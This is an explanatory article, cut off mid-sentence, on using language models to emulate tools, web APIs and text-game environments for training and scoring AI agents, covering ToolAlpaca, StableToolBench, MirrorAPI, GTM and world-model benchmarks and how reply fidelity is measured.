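# Language models used to emulate tools, APIs and software environments

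## Tool calls, observations and what a language model replaces

A language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot look up a train time, move money or delete a file. To make such actions possible, developers connect the model to tools. The model writes a structured request, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as text. A model that works this way, step by step, is called an agent. Its tools are often web services with an API (application programming interface, the fixed set of requests that other programs may send), but they can also be databases, search engines, browsers or command lines.

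Since late 2022, people have also used a second language model in place of the tool. This emulator takes the agent's request and writes what the tool might have returned. The agent can then carry on, although no flight has been booked and no file deleted. Developers use these replies to train agents, score them and look for dangerous behaviour. How much to trust the results depends on what counts as a good reply, which can mean at least four different things.

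### The agent loop

Most agents run on a loop that *ReAct* (2022) introduced, in which the model writes a thought, then an action, then receives an observation, and repeats. A thought is the model's reasoning in words. It changes nothing outside the model, so no observation follows from it. An action is usually a tool call, which consists of a function's name and its arguments. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes the same loop, adds that the tool's return value becomes the observation, and that the software around the model appends it to the context, the text that the model reads before its next step. The full record of thoughts, calls and observations on one task is called a trajectory.

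Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves Leeds for York. The agent writes a call to a timetable function with the two station names. The railway's server runs the query and sends back a list of departures. The list enters the context, and the agent either makes another call or answers the user.

*CAI Fluency* (2025), a framework for teaching the use of AI in cybersecurity, divides the loop into five steps and separates execution from observation. This division is better for present purposes because the agent does not see execution, only the text that comes afterwards. If something else produces text of the same form, the loop keeps running, and the context may contain no sign of the change.

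Emulation in this sense means replacing execution, which excludes some work that sounds similar. In *LLMs in the Imaginarium*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) had a model make up plausible user requests for 50 APIs, but they sent the resulting calls to the real services. When they left out the execution feedback, a small model fine-tuned on the resulting examples chose the right API with the right arguments 50.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% with it. Agents learn a good deal from this feedback, which is one reason it matters whether a real service or a language model produces it.

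### From a pretend terminal to training data

The idea reached a wide public through a post by Jonas Degrave, which Willison (2022) linked to on 5 December 2022. Degrave had told OpenAI's new chatbot, ChatGPT, to behave as a Linux shell, the text window where users type commands to the operating system. He ran increasingly complex commands and got realistic output. By the end he was sending web requests to imagined copies of ChatGPT.

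Others tried the same thing that week, with mixed results. One user stored a single letter in each of four files: A, X, T and H. The pretend shell sorted the four letters correctly. The next command only had to print the files, and the output contained B, C and D, which were in none of them. (The files were named a, b, c and d, which is probably where the stray letters came from.)

*ToolAlpaca* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) used language models to generate a large and varied set of examples for teaching small models to use tools. The researchers picked 500 APIs at random from a public list and had ChatGPT write documentation for each from little more than its name and a short introduction. Language models then played a user with a request, an assistant that makes the API calls, and a "tool executor" that answers them. Because the executor wrote the responses, the real APIs were never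 called and did not have to work. The executor was prompted to check each request against the API's formal specification and reply in the specified format, with realistic data and no placeholders, or with a suitable error message if something was wrong. After filtering, the dataset contained 3,938 worked examples covering 426 tools.

### Why not call the real tool?

The most obvious reason to emulate tools is money, because training takes a very large number of calls and each one costs something. *ParaAgent* (2026) cites cost, instability and privacy as reasons to avoid live APIs altogether, and real web services fail or change often enough to spoil a long experiment. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of the environments that developers build for agents, add safety and the impossibility of rerunning the real world from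 the same starting point.

Side effects matter most when the agent may misbehave. A developer testing a customer-support agent does not want it to pay out real refunds. The emulator prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) therefore forbids any real external action, while keeping the interface the agent would use in production. Emulators also let developers test situations that are too rare to wait for. A developer who wants to know what an agent does when the payment server fails halfway through an order can have the emulator write the reply the agent would receive.

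These are reasons for using some substitute. They do not by themselves favour a language model, and developers have four kinds to choose from.

A developer can save real requests with their responses and play them back. These recorded replies are the most faithful option when a call matches one, but agents also make calls that nobody recorded. A fixed mock avoids this problem by returning the same canned answer whatever the arguments. That is often enough for a software test, but not for an agent that has to act on the answer.

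Hand-written code can emulate a tool much more fully. It is a small working copy of the tool, with its own database that keeps track of changes. Someone has to write it, though, and check that it behaves like the original. Automation has reduced that work. *VULCAN* describes a framework that builds executable, deterministic environments directly from tool schemas, the formal descriptions of what each tool accepts. Its developers built 14 environments this way and drew 78,000 training examples from them.

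A live emulator, the fourth kind, writes each reply on request and needs only a description of the tool, so it can cover a very large number of tools. The library behind *ParaAgent* holds 50,011 tool interfaces in 52 categories, too many for people to write and check working copies by hand. This count is not directly comparable with the 14 environments, because one environment may contain many tools.

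In practice, developers mix these kinds. The simulator in *ParaAgent* injects rate limits and network failures, answers valid requests with a model fine-tuned on real request-response pairs (the researchers kept 241,949), and holds a cache of real responses. It also adds the model's replies to the cache, which saves money and makes repeated calls consistent, but means that a wrong reply, once stored, is returned each time the call is repeated.

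### States, transitions and replies

A little notation makes it easier to say what an emulator has to get right. Let $s_t$ be the state of the tool before call number $t$: all its stored records, files and balances. Let $a_t$ be the call. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, describe a tool by two functions:

$$s'_t = T(s_t, a_t; \xi_t), \qquad o_t = O(s_t, a_t; \xi_t)$$

The transition function $T$ gives the state after the call, and the observation function $O$ gives the text that the agent receives. $\xi_t$ stands for whatever the program reads while running, such as the current time. If $\xi_t$ is fixed, the same call in the same state always has the same result.

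Li and colleagues use a looser version, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which both functions return probabilities, and a reward tells the agent how well it is doing. "Partially observable" is the part to hold on to. The agent never receives $s_t$. It has only the history of earlier calls and replies,

$$h_t = (a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

A real tool computes both functions on every call. Many emulators produce only the second output, the text, and developers differ a lot in what input they give the emulator to produce it. In *Seer* (2026), the emulator receives the single call and an instruction for that tool, without the surrounding conversation. The executor prompt of Tang and colleagues contains about as little, with only a specification and a request. An emulator given so little input has no information about earlier events.

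Other prompts include the history. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) gives the emulator the API's documentation, the earlier calls and responses, and also the task that the agent is trying to solve. *EnvACE* (2026) supplies the conversation so far and, where they exist, earlier real results as examples. (Revealing the task is a curious choice. A real API has no idea what its caller is after, and an emulator that has been told may lean towards whatever reply helps.)

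An emulator with only the history has to work out the state before it can answer. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, it faces a belief state, a probability for each state that the history allows:

$$b_t(s) = \Pr(S_t = s \mid h_t)$$

Its own replies then join the history, so one bad reply becomes evidence for the next. Annotators reviewing the emulator in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) noticed something of this sort. Once any turn had returned an error, the model tended to go on returning errors. (A world model is a model that predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action.)

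The alternative is to hand over the state itself. Liu and colleagues give the model the current state $s_t$, the call $a_t$ and the tool's program code $c_t$, and require two things back:

$$(\hat{o}_t, \hat{\Delta}_t) = f(s_t, a_t, c_t)$$

Here $\hat{o}_t$ is the predicted reply and $\hat{\Delta}_t$ is a list of predicted changes, which an ordinary program applies to the stored state. The emulator therefore no longer has to reconstruct the state from past calls. It can still predict the wrong changes, but someone can check the list against the changes the real code made.

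### A library with one copy left

In a hypothetical library API, member 17 uses the `borrow` call to borrow the last copy of a novel. The real call must change four fields, but the emulator's later replies are consistent with only three of those changes.

| Field | Before the call | After the real call | What the emulator's later replies imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan record | none | loan 88, member 17 | loan 88, member 17 |
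| Copies left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Due date | none | 28 October | 28 October |
| Member's loan count | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The emulator returns "Loan 88 confirmed, due 28 October", exactly the confirmation the real library system would have sent. The agent then queries the number of copies left. The emulator returns 1 instead of the correct value, 0, so the agent tells a second member that the novel is on the shelf.

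The emulated reply was plausible, meaning that it would look real to a reader who could not check it. Libraries often have one copy of a novel on the shelf. Even the agent would detect a problem only if it had requested the number of copies before the loan.

Observation fidelity is stricter because it requires the reply to match what the real tool would have returned. The confirmation meets this standard, but the answer about copies does not. State fidelity, which concerns the changes behind the replies, had already failed at the confirmation. An evaluator who checks replies one at a time will therefore pass the `borrow` call, where the error began, and blame the later answer about copies.

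The remaining sense is transfer, or whether an agent trained or scored with the emulator does equally well with the real tool. This depends on what the agent has to learn. Training with the emulator is enough if the agent only needs to learn the format of a `borrow` call, but not if it should learn to check the shelf before promising a book, because the emulated shelf never runs out of books.

Liu and colleagues report a case much like this example, in which a call to return a piece of equipment should update four fields and add a log entry. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the correct reply but missed one of the four fields and left out the log entry. It had the current state and the tool's code in its prompt, so poor memory cannot explain the errors. Real tools are also harder to emulate than the table suggests. A due date depends on today's date, and a loan number may come from a counter or a clock,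 which puts both in $\xi_t$. An emulator can only guess them unless someone supplies them.

An emulator might also get all four fields right but phrase the confirmation differently. Liu and colleagues score the reply and the resulting state separately, and they require the reply to match exactly, so a reworded confirmation counts as wrong. *Seer* instead compares the content of predicted and real responses and does not treat similar wording as a sign of factual correctness. That is closer to what an agent needs, but somebody has to judge whether the content matches.

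Published scores that appear to measure fidelity often measure plausibility. In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, four annotators gave mean scores of 4.75 for realism, 4.25 for outcome correctness and 4.5 for usefulness in training. Their instructions reasonably told them to rate each reply independently of the expected output, since a real tool may succeed one day and fail the next. The correctness score therefore reflects their informed opinion of what could have happened. Tang and colleagues report that a human annotator judged 92% of 100 sampled tool replies effective, but ChatGPT had written the documentation for those tools, including their functions, so there were no real replies to compare with the emulated ones. Li and colleagues list fidelity among the qualities of agent environments that researchers have studied too little, and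 these two evaluations support that view.

The training still worked, although nobody had shown that any emulated reply matched a real one. After Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their larger model, with 13 billion parameters, on the emulated examples, it completed 70.0% of tasks correctly with unseen emulated tools and 61.4% with 11 real APIs, as graded by GPT-4. Before fine-tuning, it scored 12.3% with the real APIs. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored 75.0% with the emulated tools and 72.8% with the real APIs, so the real tasks may have been slightly harder. Even so, most of the gain from training carried over to the real APIs.

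The kind of tool probably explains much of this. The 11 real APIs look up information such as public holidays, weather, exchange rates, dictionary entries and pictures of cats. Of the 3,938 training examples, 2,512 needed only one function call. An emulator without memory can work well for these tasks, because no answer depends on what an earlier call changed.

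## Simulated web APIs: StableToolBench and MirrorAPI

Tang and colleagues had no real replies to compare with their emulated ones. StableToolBench made that comparison possible in 2024, because its emulator stands in for web APIs that exist or did until recently. Its developers were trying to fix a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents, whose tools kept breaking.

ToolBench, a benchmark released in 2023, gives an agent a user's request and a set of APIs from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. The agent calls the APIs and writes an answer, which a language model grades. ToolBench draws on about 16,000 real APIs, so its scores depend on thousands of outside providers keeping their servers running.

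### How much of the benchmark still worked

*StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reran four agents on one group of 200 tasks, and all four scored below their published figures, by very different amounts. With the same method, GPT-3.5 fell from 54.5% to 53.2%, while ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, fell from 57.0% to 34.0%.

To see how many tools still worked, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs and sorted the replies by keyword. Of 16,464 calls, 7,311 (44.4%) succeeded, 6.4% failed for lack of authorisation, and 49.2% failed for other reasons.

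The 44.4% success rate overstates how quickly web services disappear. More than half of the unavailable calls (4,247) were parsing errors, which Guo and colleagues trace to mistakes in processing the locally stored API documentation and have since fixed. Without those calls, the success rate is about 60%. Another 2,426 calls failed because of connection problems, timeouts or rate limits, some of which may have been temporary. Even at 60%, four calls in ten fail, which is too many for a reliable benchmark.

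The grader was unstable too. ToolBench used GPT-3.5 to decide whether each task was solvable, and an agent automatically passed any task that the grader labelled unsolvable. Over six runs on the same 200 tasks, the grader labelled from 116 to 168 of them solvable. Guo and colleagues therefore kept only the 765 of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks that a panel of three language models had judged solvable, and made GPT-4 Turbo the grader. Its verdicts on 50 answers matched human labels 74% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-3.5, so all the pass rates that follow still contain a good deal of noise.

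### Stored reply, real API, then GPT-4 Turbo

StableToolBench puts a server between the agent and the APIs. When a call arrives, the server looks for a stored reply to a call with the same tool, API name and arguments. If it finds none, it sends the call to the real API. If the real API fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes the reply, using the API's documentation and up to five real calls with their responses. The server stores each new reply, from either source, and returns it whenever an agent repeats the call.

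By February 2024 the store held 164,980 replies, and in fresh runs of four older agents it answered about 97% of their calls, leaving few for the real APIs and the emulator. However, the store had been built up from runs with those same agents. An earlier version, with 91.6% of the same entries, answered only about 35% of the calls. The entries added last evidently accounted for most of the answered calls, presumably because they matched calls that these particular agents tend to make. An agent that makes different calls would get far more of its replies from the real APIs and the emulator.

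The server made scores stable. Guo and colleagues tested this by disabling some of the working tools. With real APIs alone, performance fell sharply as more tools were disabled. With the server, GPT-4's pass rate was 69.7% when every tool worked and 69.9% when half were disabled. Replacing the emulator's underlying model with another version of GPT-4 Turbo, or changing the randomness of its output, moved the scores by only a few points.

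The flat line shows that the grader accepts about as many answers when the emulator replaces half of the working tools, but it doesn't show whether those answers are true.

The emulator's instructions may lead it to return content when a real API would return an error. Each reply has one field for errors and one for content, and the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo that the error field "should remain empty". They also asked for 100 to 200 words of rich, practical content, and told the model to use its own judgment if the real examples were mostly error messages. If an agent called a weather API without naming a city, for example, an emulator following these instructions would return a forecast, while a real API would probably return an error.

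The instruction made some sense in context, because it was meant to keep agents from losing points for failures they didn't cause, such as a server being down. But it also removes failures that result from the agent's own mistakes.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule in *CM2*, which trains agents in an environment with more than 5,000 tools. The environment replays a recorded reply if one exists and otherwise has a language model write one, without calling the real API. The researchers also found that rewarding an agent at more points along its trajectory can amplify the noise from emulated tools and model graders enough to destabilise training.

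### The "Turing test"

Guo and colleagues tested how realistic the emulated replies were with what they call a "Turing test". They paired real replies with emulated ones for 70 APIs that still worked. Three annotators read each API's description and compared the two replies, judging which looked more like an actual API response overall, which kept more closely to the documented format, and which better fulfilled the request. They could also declare a tie.

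The annotators could not reliably tell the emulated replies from the real ones. A large share of the comparisons ended in ties, and the emulated replies tended to win the rest, which surprised the researchers. A perfect copy should win about as often as it loses, so the annotators must have been responding to something other than where the replies came from. The emulator's prompt may explain the preference, because it instructed GPT-4 Turbo to be informative, relevant and tidy, while the programmers who wrote the real APIs had no such instructions.

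The annotators also had only a description of what each API does, so they could not check the replies against its records. A reply that lists three hotels in Leeds with prices and star ratings looks plausible whether or not the hotels exist. The test therefore measures plausibility rather well but has almost no bearing on observation fidelity.

Guo and colleagues accept that an emulator's answer may differ from the real one, as long as it is reasonable. If a user asks about today's weather, the emulator does not need to retrieve the actual temperature, only to return a plausible one.

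This position is quite defensible for testing whether an agent can pick the weather API, fill in the arguments and pass on the number, since any sensible number will do. It is harder to defend when several replies have to agree. An agent might search for hotels, receive a hotel's ID, and use it to request the details. GPT-4 Turbo receives the documentation, the examples and the current call, but not the agent's earlier calls, so the details may belong to a different hotel. The store doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees the same reply to the same call.

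Even occasional errors add up, because agents usually make several calls. If 90% of emulated replies were reasonable and errors were independent, an agent making five calls would receive five reasonable replies only 59% of the time.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the emulator fell back on a few stock answers, and found that it did not. When they made five different calls to each of 60 emulated APIs, only two APIs repeated a response. They also plotted real and emulated replies from 246 APIs by meaning, and the two sets were similarly varied. Language models produce varied text easily, however, and an emulator that invented a different hotel for every call would do very well on both checks.

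### Training an emulator on real replies

StableToolBench depended on a commercial model that its owner might change at any time, and in 2024 Guo and colleagues thought no open model was good enough to replace it, so they set out to train one. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the result, an emulator called MirrorAPI. It was built by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a large collection of API requests and responses.

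The researchers gave GPT-4o the documentation of each API on RapidAPI that still responded, and had it generate situations in which someone might use the API, then requests to fit those situations. Generating the situations first helped because requests written directly from the documentation tended to be simple and alike. The researchers then sent the requests to the real APIs and recorded the responses. They collected 95,872 request-response pairs covering 7,500 APIs and held back 600 pairs for testing.

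GPT-4o wrote some of these pairs, imitating ten real examples at a time, to enlarge the dataset and add examples for APIs that had few. The researchers also had GPT-4o remove recorded pairs in which the real response departed from the documentation, because much of the documentation on RapidAPI is badly written and they thought contradictory examples can harm training. But an emulator can learn how an API departs from its documentation only from recordings. MirrorAPI therefore learned from APIs that behave more or less as documented, a sample that makes APIs look more consistent with their documentation than they are.

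The researchers also filtered failed calls. They removed failures caused by lost connections, timeouts, missing pages and refused authorisation, and kept around 10,000 caused by the caller's mistakes, such as a missing argument or an invalid value. This improved on StableToolBench, where GPT-4 Turbo was told not to report errors.

API documentation usually describes what an API does but not how it does it. Guo and colleagues therefore gave OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview the documentation, a request and the real response, and had it explain the probable mechanism in up to 300 words without revealing the response. For an address search that completes what a user has typed, the explanation might be that the API matches the typed letters against a list of places and ranks the matches. The researchers paired 44,440 examples with such explanations. MirrorAPI learned to work in two modes, writing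 either an explanation followed by the reply or only the reply.

The explanations helped less than one might hope. On successful calls to unfamiliar APIs, MirrorAPI scored 6.86 out of 10, and a version trained without any explanations scored 6.70. It also did slightly better when it wrote only the reply, so the researchers made that the default. The synthetic pairs seem to have mattered more, since removing them as well brought the score down to 6.26. (These are o1-preview's guesses about code it had never seen, and a guess that fits one response may not fit the next.)

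### Three ways to score a reply

MirrorAPI's tests include 300 calls, 200 successful and 100 failed, to APIs that were absent from its training data. The researchers scored the emulated replies in three ways.

For one score, GPT-4o acts as a judge. It reads the documentation, the request, the real reply and the emulated reply, then rates the emulated reply. The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, but the judge's instructions start it at 0. The judge is supposed to ignore how similar the two replies are and give full marks to any reply that the API could reasonably have given. This again tests plausibility, although the judge can at least tell from the real reply whether the real call failed.

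The other two scores do measure similarity. BLEU, a measure borrowed from machine translation, counts how many short runs of words the two texts share:

$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of $n$-word runs in the emulated reply that also occur in the real one, and $B$ is a penalty for emulated replies shorter than the real one. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

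For cosine similarity, a separate model $E$ turns each reply into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. With $r_n$ for the real reply to call $n$ and $\hat{r}_n$ for the emulated one, the score over $N$ calls is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos\big(E(r_n), E(\hat{r}_n)\big).$$

Neither measure gives special weight to the words that matter. Suppose the real reply is "The temperature in Leeds is 14 degrees and the sky is clear", and the emulator writes 9 instead of 14. Its reply matches 11 of the 12 words, 9 of 11 pairs of adjacent words, 7 of 10 triples and 5 of 9 runs of four. The BLEU score is about 73, although the one fact the user wanted is wrong. MirrorAPI's BLEU score on the APIs with the most training examples was 74.2. An emulator could reach that score by getting most replies exactly right, or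 by getting the layout right every time and inventing the values.

### Why failing calls look so different

The table gives the scores on calls to unfamiliar APIs.

| Emulator | Successful calls: judge | Successful calls: BLEU | Successful calls: cosine | Failing calls: judge | Failing calls: BLEU | Failing calls: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 13.4 | 63.1 | 2.06 | 10.7 | 36.0 |
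| o1-preview | 7.67 | 19.2 | 65.6 | 1.81 | 8.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2.99 | 7.5 | 53.5 | 1.71 | 9.2 | 36.3 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 35.6 | 69.9 | 8.28 | 89.9 | 94.1 |

On successful calls, training raised a weak model's judge score from 2.99 to 6.86, above GPT-4o's. The highest score went to o1-preview, which had no training for the task. MirrorAPI's replies share more wording with the real ones, but the judge rated o1-preview's as a better fit to the documentation and the request. Since o1-preview dates from 2024, later reasoning models may well do better still from a prompt alone.

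On failing calls, GPT-4o's score falls from 5.93 to 2.06 and o1-preview's falls further, while MirrorAPI's rises to 8.28. This partly reflects a small specialist model's better ability to recognise bad requests, but at least two other factors contribute.

MirrorAPI reaches a BLEU score of 89.9 on failing calls to unfamiliar APIs, but only 35.6 on successful ones. The formulaic wording of error messages would explain this gap. Many APIs on the same marketplace probably report a missing argument in nearly the same words, and the 100 failing test calls come from just 22 APIs. A model trained on around 10,000 failures can learn the usual wording and reuse it for an unfamiliar API. Successful replies contain names, prices and dates that the model cannot predict. The gap is therefore poor evidence that MirrorAPI has learned more about how APIs fail than about how they succeed.

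The gap in judge scores may come from the prompt. Formulaic wording does not explain it, since the judge is instructed to ignore wording. MirrorAPI's standard prompt still includes instructions to leave the error field empty and to reflect the API's intended function even if the arguments are wrong. MirrorAPI was trained to disregard these instructions, but an untrained model given the same prompt would be marked down for following them.

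The prompt for the mode with explanations allows the error field to be filled if there is a problem with the input. In this mode, GPT-4o reasoned about the mechanism before replying and scored 3.72 on failing calls, so some of the gap probably comes from the instructions. That score is still far below MirrorAPI's 8.28, and the rest of the gap may well reflect what MirrorAPI learned from real failures.

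MirrorAPI also did well on successful calls to APIs from its training data, with judge scores from 8.63 to 8.76. BLEU fell from 86.3 for the APIs with the fewest examples in that data to 74.2 for those with the most, perhaps because the rarely sampled APIs have shorter or more repetitive replies.

MirrorAPI was trained on more than 7,000 real APIs, but it at first did poorly at emulating responses to calls made by other people's agents. On 200 such calls from the store of StableToolBench, its developers' earlier benchmark, it received a judge score of only 4.76 and a BLEU score of 27.1. After the researchers fine-tuned it on about 110,000 further entries from the same store, the scores rose to 8.82 and 84.9. They describe these entries as real API data, although the 2024 server also stored replies that GPT-4 Turbo had written. If any of those remained, MirrorAPI was trained partly on the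 old emulator's output.

### The same requests in three environments

The scores so far are for single replies. Guo and colleagues (2025) also gave agents whole tasks and compared their performance when using real APIs, GPT-4o as the emulator, and MirrorAPI. This comes much closer to testing whether results from an emulator carry over to real APIs.

Many of the real APIs used in StableToolBench's tasks were no longer available, so reusing those tasks would have given the emulators, which are always available, an unfair advantage. The researchers instead had GPT-4o write new requests, each needing two to five APIs that still worked. They then ran agents on these requests with the real APIs and dropped every request for which an API turned out not to be working, which left 158 requests.

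Three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA, attempted the tasks, each with two methods of searching for a solution. In all six cases, scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs, while scores with GPT-4o as the emulator were significantly lower. This is the best evidence in either paper that training on real replies improves an emulator. A prompted GPT-4 model had comfortably passed the 2024 "Turing test", so passing that test is weak evidence that an emulator will produce the same scores as the real APIs.

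The meaning of the close match is less clear. One of the two measures, final answer completeness, comes from a small model that is given only the user's request and the agent's final answer. Under its lenient instructions, an answer counts as solved if it makes a genuine attempt at every part of the request, even if the facts are wrong, unless it contains a severe error that conflicts with common knowledge. An agent that passes on an invented exchange rate will therefore score as well as one that passes on the real rate. The measure can detect an environment that leaves agents with nothing to report, which MirrorAPI's evidently does not do.

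The other measure is a pass rate, with GPT-4o as the grader. This comparison is also between averages, so two environments can have the same pass rate even if agents succeed at different tasks in each. A developer who wants to know whether a particular agent can handle a particular request needs the environments to agree on individual tasks.

The comparison used only requests whose real APIs worked. This was fair, but it means the results apply only when the APIs work, and real agents also encounter failures. In one of ToolBench's old records, an agent looks up a phone number and receives a web page with the heading "Oops! An Error Occurred". MirrorAPI never saw such pages in training because the filter removed them, and the comparison contains no requests that would have produced one. Guo and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding failures by hand. *ParaAgent* later did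 roughly that.

The missing failures may even change which agents score best. A simple agent works in a straight line from request to answer, while one that uses depth-first search can back out of a dead end and try another route. In StableToolBench's 2024 results, depth-first search raised GPT-3.5's average pass rate from 46.6% to 63.0%. With the retrained version of MirrorAPI as the environment, GPT-4o scored 32.0% in a straight line and 30.9% with depth-first search. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the models and graders differ. But the researchers think the advantage shrank because fewer APIs fail, which leaves less to retry. If they are right, a developer who relied on the emulated scores might drop the retry mechanism as a waste of money, then find that the agent needs it when real APIs fail.

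### Twenty thousand tools and no recordings

MirrorAPI needs recordings, so it can only learn from APIs that somebody can call. The Generalist Tool Model, presented in *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does not need them. It has only 1.5 billion parameters and was fine-tuned to emulate more than 20,000 tools in 300 fields, including finance, medicine and robotics. Speed was a large part of the motivation, because a web search API may take two or three seconds per query and allow only 100 queries a minute, which is very slow for a training run that needs millions of queries.

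A language model invented many of the tools. It proposed fields such as insurance, divided them into subfields, and wrote specifications for tools that might exist in each. The researchers added specifications from two existing datasets and removed near-duplicates. A language model then wrote example requests and responses for each tool. An example entered the training data only if it had the right format and a language model judged that its arguments were not contradictory and its response made sense for the request.

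Ren and colleagues pay more attention to context than MirrorAPI's developers did. Some of their examples are conversations in which related tools are called one after another, and each turn builds on information from earlier ones. Training on these examples gives an emulator at least some practice at producing consistent responses, which might help with the hotel whose details have to match an earlier search. Whether the emulator also keeps track of what each call has changed is a separate question, which needs the kind of exact test that Liu and colleagues designed.

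The researchers report that the model works much faster than real tools, with output of comparable quality. The speed claim is easy to believe, but the quality claim is harder to interpret because an invented tool has no real output to compare against. Its responses can only be checked against the specification, and a language model had already judged that the training examples met that standard. The emulator can be consistent, well formatted and useful for practice, but observation fidelity cannot be assessed for much of its tool collection.

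Ren and colleagues deliberately generated faulty calls, with arguments of the wrong type, missing arguments, superfluous arguments or nonsensical values, and paired each with a suitable error message. Because all four are mistakes by the caller, an agent trained with this emulator can learn to correct a badly written call, but these examples give it no practice with a correct call that fails because the server is down.

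## Predicting the hidden state: text games and EnvSimBench

To test whether a language model can work out what a call changes, researchers need an environment, such as a text game, whose true state they can read after every step. The player types a command like "turn on sink" and reads a description of the result, while a program records every object in the game and its properties. Researchers can compare a model's prediction with that record, including the parts the player never sees.

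### Thirty-one text games

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built such a test from 31 small games about everyday and scientific tasks, such as mixing paint. They followed the winning route through each game and recorded every valid action one step away from it. This gave them 76,369 transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the resulting state. For each verb, they selected up to ten transitions that changed the state and up to ten that did not, giving a test set of 2,954.

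GPT-4 received the true current state, the action and, in most runs, a set of rules explaining the game's objects and actions. It predicted the next state, the score and whether the game was over. Its best result on transitions that changed something was 59.9%, when it had rules written by a human expert and output the whole new state. When it listed only the changes, under the same rules, it scored 51.6%.

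Many actions have both a direct and an indirect effect. For example, turning on a sink directly sets it to "on" and indirectly fills the cup standing in it. When GPT-4 had to predict only direct effects, it scored up to 77.1% on cases where there was one, but it never scored above 49.7% on indirect effects. When it had to predict both at once, it more often left out the indirect ones. It handled simple true-or-false properties well and made most of its mistakes on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

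Four of the researchers attempted some of the same predictions and scored 80% on average, compared with 49% for GPT-4. People can evidently do the task, but the size of the gap is not very informative, because the researchers chose the five games on which GPT-4 did worst and tried to include equal numbers of predictions it had got right and wrong.

### Ten steps at 59.9%

Wang and colleagues drew a bleak conclusion from their best score. Suppose that each step is right with probability $p$, that errors are independent and that no error is ever repaired. The state is then still right after $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. For ten steps,

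$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006,$$

or about 0.6%. GPT-4 never took ten steps in a row, however. Every prediction started from the true state, so the 0.6% is only as good as the assumptions behind it.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard. Suppose GPT-4 was right 95% of the time in half of the games and 24.8% of the time in the other half. The average would still be 59.9%, but the state would be right after ten steps in about 30% of runs, nearly all of them in the easy games. GPT-4's accuracy varies a good deal between games, and in one about taking a photograph it got none of the sampled transitions right.

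Later actions can also cancel errors. If an emulator wrongly leaves a tap running and the agent then turns it off, the state is correct again, unless the bath has already overflowed. But a model that starts from a wrong state may be more likely to make further mistakes, which would push the true figure below the estimate.

Later experiments measured accuracy over several steps. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) reports that a small model trained on mazes predicted 98.09% of observations exactly and 86.9% of whole trajectories at a depth of eight steps. Independent errors would give $0.9809^8$, or 85.7%, so multiplying the per-step accuracies works well in this case. But a trajectory counted as exact only if every observation in it was exact, so a single error made it count as wrong even if the model's later predictions were correct.

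A more forgiving test came from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*. They fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to emulate several text environments, let agents attempt tasks inside the emulator, and then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio divides the success rate of the replayed actions by the agents' success rate when they work in the real environment directly:

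$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success of replayed actions}}{\text{success in the real environment}}$$

In TextWorld, a text adventure, the emulator matched the real next state 70.6% of the time. By the compounding formula, about 3% of ten-step runs would be free of errors, but the consistency ratio, which measures performance over whole tasks, was 0.92. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the emulator was more accurate on single steps (79.1%) but had a lower consistency ratio (0.67).

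Differences in wording probably explain much of the TextWorld result. The game can describe the same state in several ways, so Li and colleagues treat exact match there as a lower bound. WebShop's replies contain search results, which an emulator cannot work out from the earlier pages. An agent that buys a product the emulator invented will fail when its actions are replayed on the real site.

Li and colleagues' formula for the ratio compares overall success rates in the emulator and in reality. This is a weakness, because the ratio can exceed 1, and it can be close to 1 even if the agent succeeds at different tasks in the two environments. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, instead describes the ratio as the share of successes in the emulator that are also successes in reality.

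Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, reused the 31 games. They wrote a fixed strategy for each game and had GPT-4o predict the state changes, from which they rebuilt the full state for further predictions. The number of steps was a poor predictor of difficulty. Success depended mostly on a few key steps, and a long game without a hard step could be easier than a short game with one. I would not dismiss the compounding argument, though.

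 In a banking tool, where almost every transfer matters, most steps are key steps.

### Reinforcement learning on the same games

A year later, in *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen, on the same dataset. They first fine-tuned it on 4,237 correct worked answers from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning. The model wrote five predictions for each transition, a program scored them against the true next state, and training made the better-than-average predictions more likely.

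The researchers tried two rewards. The binary reward was 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 for anything else. The other gave partial credit:

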